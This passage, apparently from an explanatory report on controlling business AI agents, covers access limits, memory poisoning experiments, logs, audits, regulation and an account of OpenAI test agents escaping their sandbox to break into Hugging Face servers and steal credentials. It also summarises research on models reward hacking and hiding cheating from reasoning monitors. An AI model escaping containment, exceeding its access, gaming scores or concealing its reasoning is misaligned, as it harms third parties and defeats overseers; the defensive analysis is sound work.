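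The wholesaler could also stop taking account numbers from the agent, as Terminal 3 does. The agent would ask to pay "supplier 212", and the accounting software would look up the account number in a register that only authorised employees could change. The false details in the agent's memory would then not have affected any payment. A fraudster would have to trick an employee into changing the register, which firms already have procedures to prevent.

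### When nobody can foresee what the agent will need

Least privilege is fairly easy to apply to the wholesaler's agent because purchasing follows a routine. It is much harder to apply to an agent with an open-ended task, such as finding out why deliveries have been late since March, because the search might lead to warehouse records, emails with a courier, staff schedules or a software fault. Booth and colleagues raised this problem but did not solve it.

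A firm could give the agent broad access from the start. Stability Solutions, a company in the US and Singapore, does this with 26 internal agents that run around the clock. According to its case study in the Singapore framework, the agents have access to as much information as possible so that they can coordinate work between teams. For example, they can warn engineers that a planned upgrade clashes with a marketing campaign, which agents confined to one team's files would miss.

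The company was more careful with Howard, an agent that answers outsiders' questions. Howard has its own memory, filled with information that the internal agents select for it, and employees vet outsiders' messages before Howard receives them. The extra care is sensible, but Howard could still disclose confidential information if the internal agents misjudge what is safe to share.

At the other extreme, the agent could start with almost no permissions and ask for each new one. This keeps its access narrow but may overwhelm employees with requests, and a person who doesn't know why deliveries are late can't easily judge whether the agent needs the staff schedules.

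Policies based on the circumstances of a request can reduce the number of questions. Booth and colleagues are considering Next Generation Access Control, a standard that bases decisions on attributes of the user and the resource and can update permissions in response to events. For example, when an employee opens an investigation into late deliveries, the policy could let the agent read delivery records from March onwards, then withdraw that access when the employee closes the investigation. Someone still has to write the policy, but they only have to foresee types of work, not each step.

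Computer-use agents are difficult to limit even with a good policy because they operate a screen, keyboard and mouse instead of calling specific tools. Such an agent can do almost anything that its user account can do in a browser. Removing a payment tool won't stop it from spending money if it can still open the bank's website, so a firm has to restrict the user account and the websites the agent can open.

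For most unpredictable tasks, it makes sense to give an agent broader permission to read than to act. The agent investigating late deliveries could have broad access to read business records for a few days, but no ability to change them, send messages outside the firm or spend money. Blocking outside messages matters because an agent with broad read access could otherwise leak what it reads. If the agent found that the courier's contract was to blame, it would report this to an employee, who could then give it a narrower task with permission to request quotes from other couriers. The handover would take some time, but the employee would know what the agent wanted to do before deciding what access it needed.

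## Who controls what an agent remembers?

An agent that reads business records can keep notes on them after its access ends. A firm's access rules usually cover the original records but not the notes. The firm owns the database that holds the notes, but the model selects much of what goes into it, and anyone who can send the agent a document can influence that selection.

### What an agent stores and how it comes back

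Agent memory comes in roughly four kinds, and one product may combine several.

| Kind of memory | What it holds | Example at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Facts and summaries that the model extracts from its work | Supplier 212 needs ten days' notice |
| Past conversations | Messages and results, word for word | A price negotiation with a sales clerk |
| Learned procedures | Steps that worked on an earlier task | How to resubmit a rejected invoice |
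| Indexed documents | Files that the firm loads for the agent to search | Contracts and product catalogues |

An agent that keeps only notes may lose the evidence behind them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can keep using a stored result after the original input is gone. The survey also treats learned procedures as vulnerable to tampering, so a firm that checks only stored facts would miss a corrupted procedure.

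Stored text affects the agent only when the software puts it back in front of the model. Suppose the task is to pay an invoice from supplier 212. A small program called an embedding model turns the task into a long list of numbers, having already done the same for every entry in memory. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares the task's list, *q*, with an entry's list, *m*, by the cosine of the angle between them:

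cos(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| |*m*|)

A value near 1 means the two texts are about much the same thing. The software adds the text of the few entries with the highest values to the model's input, next to the instructions and the invoice. The model's weights don't change, so deleting an entry ends its direct influence, unless the agent has copied it somewhere else.

The formula does not factor in whether an entry is true or who supplied it, so a false account number for supplier 212 can score as high as the real one.

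### False entries that wait

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested how easily an outsider could exploit this. They set up a simulated office assistant with five memory systems and four models, and fed it five days of invented emails, meetings and calendar events. Then they sent it a misleading message by email or calendar invite, for example claiming that a colleague's email address had changed. Later, a user made an ordinary request, such as asking the assistant to email that colleague. Torres and colleagues ran each of the 16 scenarios five times.

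The assistants stored the false content about 98 percent of the time and acted on it about 60 percent of the time. The least vulnerable system, ExpeL, acted on it in 28 to 63 percent of cases, depending on the model. ExpeL stores earlier action plans and uses them as examples, which may explain why it relied less on a false fact. But it followed a standard prompt injection 92 percent of the time, while the same attack almost always failed against three of the other systems.

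Filters designed for prompt injection gave little protection. One specialised detector caught none of the messages. A ChatGPT model caught 85 percent of the messages written as orders, but only 6 percent of those written as polite requests or false statements of fact. A notice that a supplier has changed banks is written as a statement of fact, so a filter for suspicious commands would probably miss it.

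Torres and colleagues chose the models partly on cost, and stronger models might resist more of these attacks. The experiment also used a week of invented office work, so its percentages are a poor guide to the risk at any particular firm.

### How far the defences helped

The same experiment tested three filters for new memory entries. In the simplest, a model judges whether an entry is likely to be useful. With ChatGPT as the judge, this filter admitted about 97 percent of the false entries.

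The second filter has a model score each entry from 0 to 1 on its origin (*o*), trustworthiness (*r*), type (*t*) and usefulness for future tasks (*u*). Ordinary code then calculates two numbers:

usefulness = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

vulnerability = *t* × (1 − *o*)

The filter admits an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction scores 1.0 for type, contact information 0.1 and a fact 0. This would have been a bad filter for the wholesaler. If the model classed bank details as contact information, their vulnerability could never exceed 0.1, even if they came from an unknown source. If it also rated them essential, their usefulness would be at least 0.6 even with no trust, and the fraudster's account number would go into memory.

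The strictest filter uses a seven-item checklist. It rejects outright any entry that seems too likely to change the agent's behaviour harmfully, and it also considers whether the entry contradicts existing memories. A second model then looks for signs that the entry manipulated the first model. With three of the models, the share of false entries admitted fell to an average of 15 percent. With Llama 3.1 8B, which had trouble with the format, it was still 77 percent.

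Torres and colleagues then added a second check that runs when the software retrieves an entry. It removes entries that are irrelevant, contain instructions, contradict trusted information, or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. Together with the strictest filter, this check brought the share of attacks that worked from start to finish below 12 percent, or 20 percent with Llama. The assistants remained almost as useful.

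That is a large improvement, but an attacker can send more than one message. If each attempt had an independent 12 percent chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 72 percent chance of at least one success. The attackers in the experiment also didn't know about the defence, so they didn't try to evade it.

*MemPoison* (2026) reports that checks made when an agent writes to memory are much less effective against anything more complicated than a plain false entry. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that handle health records, finds that a filter with a badly set trust threshold can block every entry or miss the subtle false ones. A firm could also make its agent store and retrieve less, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that agents are good at long tasks partly because they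 store and retrieve freely. Filters are worth having, but a firm shouldn't let an agent send $45,000 to an account just because the account number passed a filter.

### Private data, shared stores and successors

True information can also cause trouble. Suppose a courier's driver emails to say that a hospital appointment will delay Friday's delivery. The agent reschedules the delivery and stores the reason. Four months later, an employee asks which drivers are unreliable, and the memory search returns the note. The agent was allowed to read the email and the employee was allowed to ask about deliveries, but the driver had no reason to expect that the appointment would count against them.

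UK data protection law restricts this kind of reuse. In the chapter on agents in a January 2026 report, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says that organisations must have a clear purpose for using personal information, in line with what people would reasonably expect (ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*). Health information has extra protection. The agent could have avoided the problem by storing only the new delivery date. If it needs to store private information, the note should have the same access rules as the original email.

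When several agents share a memory store, one agent's mistake can affect the others. The ICO uses the term "cascading hallucinations" for plausible but false information that spreads through shared databases and messages into later decisions. The wholesaler's four in-house agents share a store, so all four could have used the fraudster's account number. But one correction to a shared store can also reach every agent that uses it. The rented subagent keeps its own memory on the vendor's systems, where the wholesaler can't search for or delete entries without the vendor's help. If the vendor keeps all its customers' data in one store, the wholesaler's prices could turn up in an answer to a competitor.

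Copying memory to a successor, such as a new model or a replacement agent, carries over old errors and can make them harder to trace. If the old model summarises its notes for the new one, the summary might include an account number but not the document it came from. It is safer to transfer the original entries with their source records, leaving out any that are expired or disputed. The firm also needs a list of past deletions, because restoring an old backup could bring back deleted entries.

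### Controls on the memory store

A firm can attach a record to every entry. For the wholesaler's false bank details, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | M-2291 |
| Content | Account number for supplier 212 |
| Source | Email attachment from outside the firm, with a link to the file |
| Written by | PA-0417 in month three, with the model version |
| Purpose | Paying supplier 212 |
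| Derived from | No earlier entry |
| Status | Unverified, may not affect payments |
| Expiry | 90 days after the last verification, or after writing if there was none |

Ordinary software should record the source of each entry, because a model could copy a false source from the document. When the agent combines several entries into a summary, the new entry should list all of them and take the status of the least trusted. Otherwise an unverified account number could become trusted just because the agent had summarised it.

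Separate memory stores for each client or task limit how far private data and mistakes can spread. They also stop an agent from applying what it learned on one job to another, so a firm might share product information widely but keep contracts and personal details in separate stores.

An entry's expiry date should depend on when someone last verified it, not on when the agent last used it. If each use extended the date, a false entry that the agent used often would never expire. Bank details might last 90 days after verification, while the dimensions of a pallet could last for years.

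A person should review a memory entry before it can affect a payment. This is manageable if the review covers only a few kinds of entry, such as account numbers and payment terms. The payment software can enforce the rule for account numbers by rejecting any that aren't in a register controlled by employees, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model to identify where a number came from.

Dated snapshots, which are copies of the whole store taken at regular intervals, let an investigator see when an entry first appeared and what else changed at the time. The firm should keep them where the agent can't alter them. Restoring an old snapshot is a crude way to fix an error. If the wholesaler went back to month two, it would lose more than six months of good entries along with the bad one. It would do better to delete the false entry and everything derived from it, then use the snapshots to check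 that nothing was missed.

### From month three to month nine

Suppose supplier 212 is a seasonal business that sends no invoices until month nine. In month three, the agent reads the supplier's document and writes a note with the false account number. No payment is due, so nothing looks wrong. In month six, the new model gets the whole memory store, including the note. In month nine, four invoices arrive. For each one, the memory search finds the note because it is about paying supplier 212, and the model puts the false number into a payment request.

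| Control | Effect on the false bank details |
|---|---|
| Source record | Identifies the document, but doesn't block a payment by itself |
| Separate store for each supplier | No effect, because the agent used the details for the right supplier |
| 90-day expiry | Removes the details in month six, unless the agent reads the document again |
| Review before an entry can affect payments | Catches them in month three, if the reviewer phones the supplier on a number the firm already had |
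| Weekly snapshots | Show which week the entry appeared, but only after the loss |

Review would have caught the false details. The expiry date would have helped only because of the supplier's schedule. If the invoices had arrived in month five, the money would have gone before the entry expired. A source record makes review much easier because the reviewer can see that the new number came from an email attachment and that nobody had confirmed it.

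### Erasure against record-keeping

The UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, gives people the right to see the personal information an organisation holds about them, to have it corrected and, in many cases, to have it erased. It protects only living individuals, so it covers a sole trader's bank details and the driver's hospital appointment, but usually not a large supplier's bank details.

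If the driver asked for a copy of their information, the wholesaler would normally have one month to provide it. It would have to search free-text notes that might identify them only as "the Friday driver". The ICO warns that complicated data flows between agents could make it harder to find a person's information or trace the source of an error.

Other duties require the firm to keep records. UK companies must generally keep the records behind their tax returns for six years, and courts expect the parties to a dispute to preserve relevant documents. After the theft, the wholesaler would need the false entry, its source and the relevant snapshots as evidence, so it should copy the memory store before cleaning it.

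The law resolves part of this conflict. Under Article 17 of the UK GDPR, the right to erasure doesn't apply where an organisation needs the information to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. This exemption covers only what is necessary for that purpose. A lawsuit over four payments wouldn't justify keeping a record of the driver's medical appointment, or keeping every snapshot indefinitely in case one became useful.

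A sensible arrangement is to remove the disputed entry from the agent's working memory and keep a copy in a restricted archive, with a reason and a deletion date, so that the firm's lawyers can still use it after the agent no longer can. The firm should keep snapshots only briefly unless they are needed for an investigation. The deletion list should identify entries by random codes rather than digital fingerprints of their content. A UK account number has only eight digits, so someone could compute the fingerprints of all 100 million possibilities and find the match.

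Deletion is much harder if a firm has used the agent's memory to train a model. The ICO accepts that removing a person's details from a trained model is still an open problem, according to *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026). This is a good reason to keep personal information in a separate store that the firm can edit.

### The ICO's inquiries into agents

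The ICO published a statement on October 8, 2026, titled "ICO secures changes from leading AI developers as scrutiny extends to AI agents". *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had made or promised changes to how they handle personal data. The changes include clearer information about how developers use people's data and better ways for people to exercise their rights.

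The ICO has also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. In some reported cases, agents bypassed protections or reached outside systems such as Hugging Face. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Stan reports these inquiries but no finding that any of the organisations broke the law through its agents.

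On the same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents, which closed on November 20. The 37-page document sets out how the ICO interprets existing law but creates no binding rules (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The responses will inform the ICO's guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which it will take into account when enforcing the law.

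*UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts 30 requests for evidence across six themes. Several directly concern memory. The ICO asks how firms keep one user's session separate from another's and how they make records tamper-evident. It also asks for real examples of how firms decide whether a new use of personal data is compatible with the original purpose. The wholesaler would have had to make that decision before using the driver's appointment to judge reliability.

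The ICO has since applied the same approach to online advertising. Its *AdTech 3.0* (November 13, 2026) concludes that AI agents don't create a new set of data protection requirements in that industry, and that an organisation can't transfer its responsibility by giving a task to an agent. The wider rules could still change, since the UK government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data intensive technologies* acknowledges that AI may test how existing data rules work in practice.

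The advertising report also says organisations should obtain evidence of their suppliers' data sources and controls rather than rely on contractual promises alone. The wholesaler could apply this to its rented subagent by planting a harmless test entry in the subagent's memory, asking the vendor to delete it, and checking whether the subagent still used it.

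## What records and audits show what an agent did?

The source record on a memory entry would lead the wholesaler back to the document with the false bank details, but it wouldn't show what the agent later did with them. The firm also needs a log, a dated record that software writes each time the agent acts. An auditor can then compare the log with the firm's rules and with outside evidence such as bank statements.

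### What a log entry should hold

Ordinary software should write the log, because a model could skip a step or describe it wrongly. The best place to do this is in the program that passes the model's requests to the firm's tools. The entry for the first payment to the fraudster might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,213 |
| Time | Month nine, day 4, 10:42:07 |
| Agent and model | PA-0417, with the exact version of the model in use since month six |
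| Principal | The wholesaler |
| Permission used | Token to create payments, up to $50,000 per order |
| Input | Invoice from supplier 212; memory entry M-2291 |
| Action | Asked the accounting software to send $45,000 to the account in M-2291 |
| Result | Accepted, with the bank's transfer reference |
| Approval | None required |
| Parent task | T-8840, pay supplier 212's invoices |
| Previous entry's hash | 9c41… |

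The input field is the most useful one here, because without it the log entry describes a routine payment to an established supplier. An investigator can use the field to look up M-2291, find the email attachment it came from, and search the log for every other action that used M-2291, which would turn up the other three payments.

The log should also include requests that the firm's systems refused. If an agent requests a $60,000 payment, is refused and then submits two payments of $30,000, the refusal makes the two payments suspicious.

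The parent task links the subagents' entries. Suppose the orchestrator, working on T-8840, asks an in-house subagent whether the goods arrived and the rented subagent whether the price is normal. Each request gets its own task number, with T-8840 as its parent, so an investigator can reconstruct the job from entries in several systems. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, uses this kind of link. Srinivasan notes on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that the project has published conventions for recording agents' actions, tool calls and decision points. By default, those conventions leave out the text of prompts and answers, which may be sensitive, so a firm that wants the input field has to switch it on.

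Handoffs between companies are harder to record. Srinivasan says that exchanges between agents typically aren't logged, and that a deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf, because an orchestrator can choose them while it runs. Srinivasan proposes a legal duty to record, at every handoff, which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. The wholesaler could record most of this for its rented subagent without a new law, since the request and the answer pass through its systems. It would need the vendor's logs to find out what happened in between.

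### What chained hashes can prove

Anyone who can edit a log can hide a theft, so the log needs some protection against its own administrators. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. If one digit of the text changes, the fingerprint changes completely. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

*h*(*n*) = H(entry *n*, *h*(*n* − 1))

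Suppose a dishonest employee changes the amount in entry 48,213 from $45,000 to $4,500. The entry's hash changes and no longer matches the copy stored in entry 48,214. The employee can correct that copy, but this changes the hash of entry 48,214, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 48,215, and so on to the end of the log.

A computer can recalculate the whole chain in seconds, so an employee who controls the entire log could still rewrite it undetected. To prevent this, the firm can send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor, every hour. A rewritten log would no longer produce the hashes that the auditor holds. Entries added since the last hash was sent remain vulnerable, which is a reason to send hashes often.

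The chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the accounting software records the wrong supplier, the chain preserves the mistake. The chain also can't show that the log is complete. If an agent makes a payment through the bank's website in a browser, the payment may never reach the logging software, and the chain will have no gap where the entry should have been. The firm can find such omissions only by comparing the log with a record that someone else keeps. For example, if the bank statement lists 2,000 payments and the log lists 1,996, four are missing from the log.

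A hash chain also makes data hard to delete, which matters if a person has a right to have their data erased. The usual solution is to keep personal details in a separate file and log only a hash of those details combined with a secret random number. When the firm deletes the file and the random number, the chain stays intact and nobody can work back from the hash to the details.

### The agent's own explanation

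Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log their intent as well as their actions in a form that others can verify. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A firm could save that text, but it may leave out what determined the action.

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where they could score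 highly by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to do so almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned the flaw in under 2 percent of cases.

Explanations that a model gives afterwards can be wrong too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the internal steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the one.

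These models are old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. Written reasoning can also be a good source of leads. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI caught far more cheating on programming tasks by reading a model's reasoning than by looking only at its actions (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, 2025). But when they trained the model to avoid incriminating thoughts, it learned to cheat without writing them down. An investigator should therefore take a sentence like "I'll skip the check" seriously, but the absence of such a sentence is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

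If the wholesaler asked its agent why it paid the fraudster, the agent might reply that it had verified the supplier's details. The wholesaler could check the log to find out whether it had. The firm can keep the agent's reasons in the log, in a field labelled as the agent's statement, so that nobody later mistakes them for a record of what happened.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used for hiring, credit scoring and border control. Three articles divide the work:

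| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |

Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. Both duties to keep logs depend on who controls the logs. If an agent runs on a vendor's servers and the customer can't download its logs, the customer may have none to keep.

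Article 12 states the purposes of the logs, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, but it lists required fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't require hash chains or links between an orchestrator's entries and its subagents'.

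None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026 for the listed high-risk uses, but the 2026 amendments postponed that date to December 2, 2027. For AI safety components in regulated products such as lifts, the date is now August 2, 2028.

The wholesaler's agent would probably be outside these rules even then, because buying stock isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The list does include assigning shifts according to warehouse workers' behaviour and scoring their performance. The six-month minimum for keeping logs would also have been too short for this case. The payments came six months after the false entry, so a firm that kept its logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the record of that entry at about the time of the payments. Firms should keep a persistent agent's logs for at least as long as the memory entries those logs explain.

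### The Stop Rogue AI Act

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a U.S. House bill that Josh Gottheimer introduced with Mike Lawler on September 9, 2026, would have NIST write standards for firms that run agents (*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). The standards would explain how to keep a continuous inventory of every agent on a firm's systems, verify who built and operates each one, monitor agents in real time, and withdraw their access.

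A proposed bill would have NIST write standards for AI agents, including standards for tamper-proof logs of their actions, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. Hash chains reveal tampering but don't prevent it, so NIST would have to decide how literally to take "tamper-proof". It would have a year from the bill's enactment to produce the standards. Most organisations could ignore them, but the bill would push companies that bid for federal contracts to comply.

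The inventory may be more valuable than the logs. An auditor can detect a gap in a known agent's log, but has no log to ask for if an employee set up an agent without telling anyone. Axios reports that the inventory would have to be machine-readable. A firm could then automatically compare it with the credentials in use on its network to look for unlisted agents.

### An agent's acts, a deployer's controls and a developer's conduct

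People use "AI audit" for at least three kinds of check. An audit of acts examines what one agent did, for example whether PA-0417 sent each payment to the right account. An audit of controls examines the deployer's safeguards, such as spending limits, access rules and reviews of memory. An audit of a developer examines the company that builds the model, including how it tests for dangerous abilities. A good result in one audit is weak evidence of a good result in the other two.

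An audit of controls can be falsely reassuring if it only tests whether each control works as designed. The wholesaler's limit of $50,000 per order would have passed, because the system would have refused a test order for $51,000. The auditor also needed to ask whether a limit on single orders was enough.

Many software vendors give their customers a SOC 2 report, an accountant's standard report on controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service from the American Institute of CPAs and a company called AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The wholesaler could ask the vendor of its rented subagent for such a report, but would still need to check that the tests covered the version it rents.

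### Which payments should an auditor check?

An audit of acts usually relies on a sample, since checking a payment properly may involve finding a contract and calling a supplier. Suppose the wholesaler's agent made 2,000 payments in the quarter under review, four of them fraudulent, and the auditor checks 100 at random. The sample misses the fraud only if all four fraudulent payments are among the 1,900 that nobody checks:

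P(at least one) = 1 − (1900/2000 × 1899/1999 × 1898/1998 × 1897/1997) ≈ 0.19

So the auditor has about a 19 percent chance of selecting at least one fraudulent payment. Larger random samples raise that chance but get expensive. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which 40 of the 2,000 payments went to accounts the firm had first used within the past 90 days.

| Payments selected | Number checked | Chance of including a fraudulent one | Time, at 15 minutes each |
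|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 19% | 25 hours |
| Random | 500 | 68% | 125 hours |
| Random | 1,054 | 95% | 264 hours |
| All payments to new accounts | 40 | 100% | 10 hours |

Selecting by risk works much better here because the fraud left a trace that the auditor could search for. Other useful criteria include payments just below a limit, several payments to one account in a short time, and payments that relied on an unverified memory entry. The auditor can apply the last criterion only if the log records which memory entries the agent used.

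The auditor should still check some payments at random, because a list of risky features covers only the kinds of fraud that someone has thought of, and a thief who knows the list can avoid those features. But finding no fraud in a random sample of 100 isn't very reassuring. Even if 58 of the 2,000 payments were fraudulent, about one sample in twenty would contain none of them.

An auditor may select a fraudulent payment and not recognise it as fraudulent. If the auditor recognises only half of the fraudulent payments selected, the 19 percent falls to about 10 percent.

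### What audits of developers leave unchecked

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of the companies that build the most powerful models. Under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, "large frontier developers" must hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must examine the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls for complying, and must have technical expertise in AI safety.

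The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it publishes in redacted form, according to Wilson Sonsini. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology reseller. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

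DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. If a developer removed an embarrassing finding and called it a trade secret, officials might not know what to ask for.

The standard is also fairly forgiving. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the auditor must judge whether the developer has "substantially complied". Much of what the auditor checks is a safety framework the developer wrote, so a company could pass by carefully following a weak plan. The framework concerns catastrophic risks, which in California's similar law means incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A $180,000 theft from a wholesaler is far below that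 level.

Six companies have promised audits sooner, but their promises are not legally binding. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI company xAI, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the results. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

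On December 3, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31. They are to set minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for the board committee to meet by then. The auditors may therefore start work before there are standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

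The accord addresses one risk that matters for agents. Its planned controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Mascellino connects this wording with recent incidents, including four in which Claude models reached outside systems without authorisation during tests. But the wholesaler's agent used the payment system as expected. An auditor at the model's developer would have no reason to look at the wholesaler's memory store, shared key or spending limit, and neither SB 315 nor the accord requires anyone else to. SB 315 and the accord also wouldn't cover the vendor that rents out the subagent, unless it was itself a frontier developer.

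Congress has considered a national version. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would certify these organisations. In July 2026, two of the draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the part on audits and transparency as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Licensing would settle who counts as a qualified auditor, but these audits, too, would examine developers.

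### Can an AI system be the auditor?

An AI system could read all 2,000 payment records in the time an accountant needs for a few, so an audit could cover every payment instead of a sample. If the system flagged all four fraudulent payments and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, a person would have 24 payments to check.

*The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* (Germer, 2026) cites large firms' recent failures to control hallucinations as a reason to doubt AI audits. This objection is strong when an AI system writes the audit's conclusions, since a reader may be unable to tell an invented finding from a real one. It is much weaker when the system only chooses which payments a person will check, because an invented suspicion then wastes 15 minutes of the reviewer's time. A missed fraud does more harm, so the firm should test the system with planted records, as it would test a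 human reviewer.

An AI auditor that uses the same model as the agent may share its weaknesses, so a document that fooled the agent may also fool the auditor. The log records the agent's inputs, so it may also contain a prompt injection that works on the auditor. The auditor should run on a different model, with permission to read the log but not to change it or make payments. Simple checks don't need a model. A short program can compare every account number with the register of approved suppliers, and it will give the same answer each time.

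### Who pays the auditor, and what may the auditor see?

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. Desai points out that the White House accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could fulfil the same promise with audits of very different quality. The criticism is fair, though Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements.

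A conflict of interest is easiest to see when the auditor helped design the controls. If the consultant who proposed the wholesaler's limit per order also audited it, they would have to criticise their own advice to report the weakness. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and undergo independent quality reviews. An auditor can also mislead without saying anything false, by agreeing to examine only the safest part of a system, so auditors should state in their reports what they left out.

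Desai warns that smaller developers may be unable to afford audits designed for the largest ones. A small deployer could therefore spend most of its audit budget on the few agents that can move money or change important records.

Confidentiality is a harder problem when the evidence belongs to several companies. The vendor's logs for the rented subagent might contain other customers' prices, so the vendor has good reason to withhold them. An independent auditor could read the logs under a confidentiality agreement and report only what concerns the wholesaler. Alternatively, the vendor could arrange each day's log entries in a tree of hashes and give the wholesaler a single hash for the whole tree. In a dispute, the vendor could disclose one entry and a short series of other hashes, which would let the wholesaler confirm that the entry had been in that day's log without seeing other customers'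 entries.

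## How is a harmful agent traced and stopped?

An auditor usually knows which agent to examine, but the victim of an attack may have only its own logs and has to work out whose agent caused the damage before anyone can switch it off. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful case because both companies involved published detailed accounts of it.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face disclosed on July 16, 2026 that a system of AI agents had broken into part of its platform's infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack in some detail but says the company did not know which model was responsible.

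The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well two of its models, an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, could find and exploit security flaws. During the tests, agents running on these models got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet. Without being told to by a human, they targeted Hugging Face because they expected to find answers to the test there.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials, copied a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

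The number of agents is harder to state because it depends on whether each model or each instance counts as one. There were two models and probably hundreds of instances. Mark (2026) puts the number of agents at more than 700 in the blog post *OpenAI’s AI agents reached the Census Bureau, SEC and Education Department*. Hugging Face instead counted actions, logging over 17,000 from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. The agents belonged to separate test runs, but they shared discoveries and stolen credentials through a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's network.

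| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool at OpenAI raises an alert. Staff trace it to the test and decide they don't need to stop it |
| July 5 | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 11–13 | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
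| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | A third alert at OpenAI leads to a wider investigation |
| July 20 | The two companies match their evidence |
| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were involved |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert of July 19, but OpenAI says this activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network that week, the company might have taken much longer to realise that its own agents were behind the break-in.

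### How the companies made the connection

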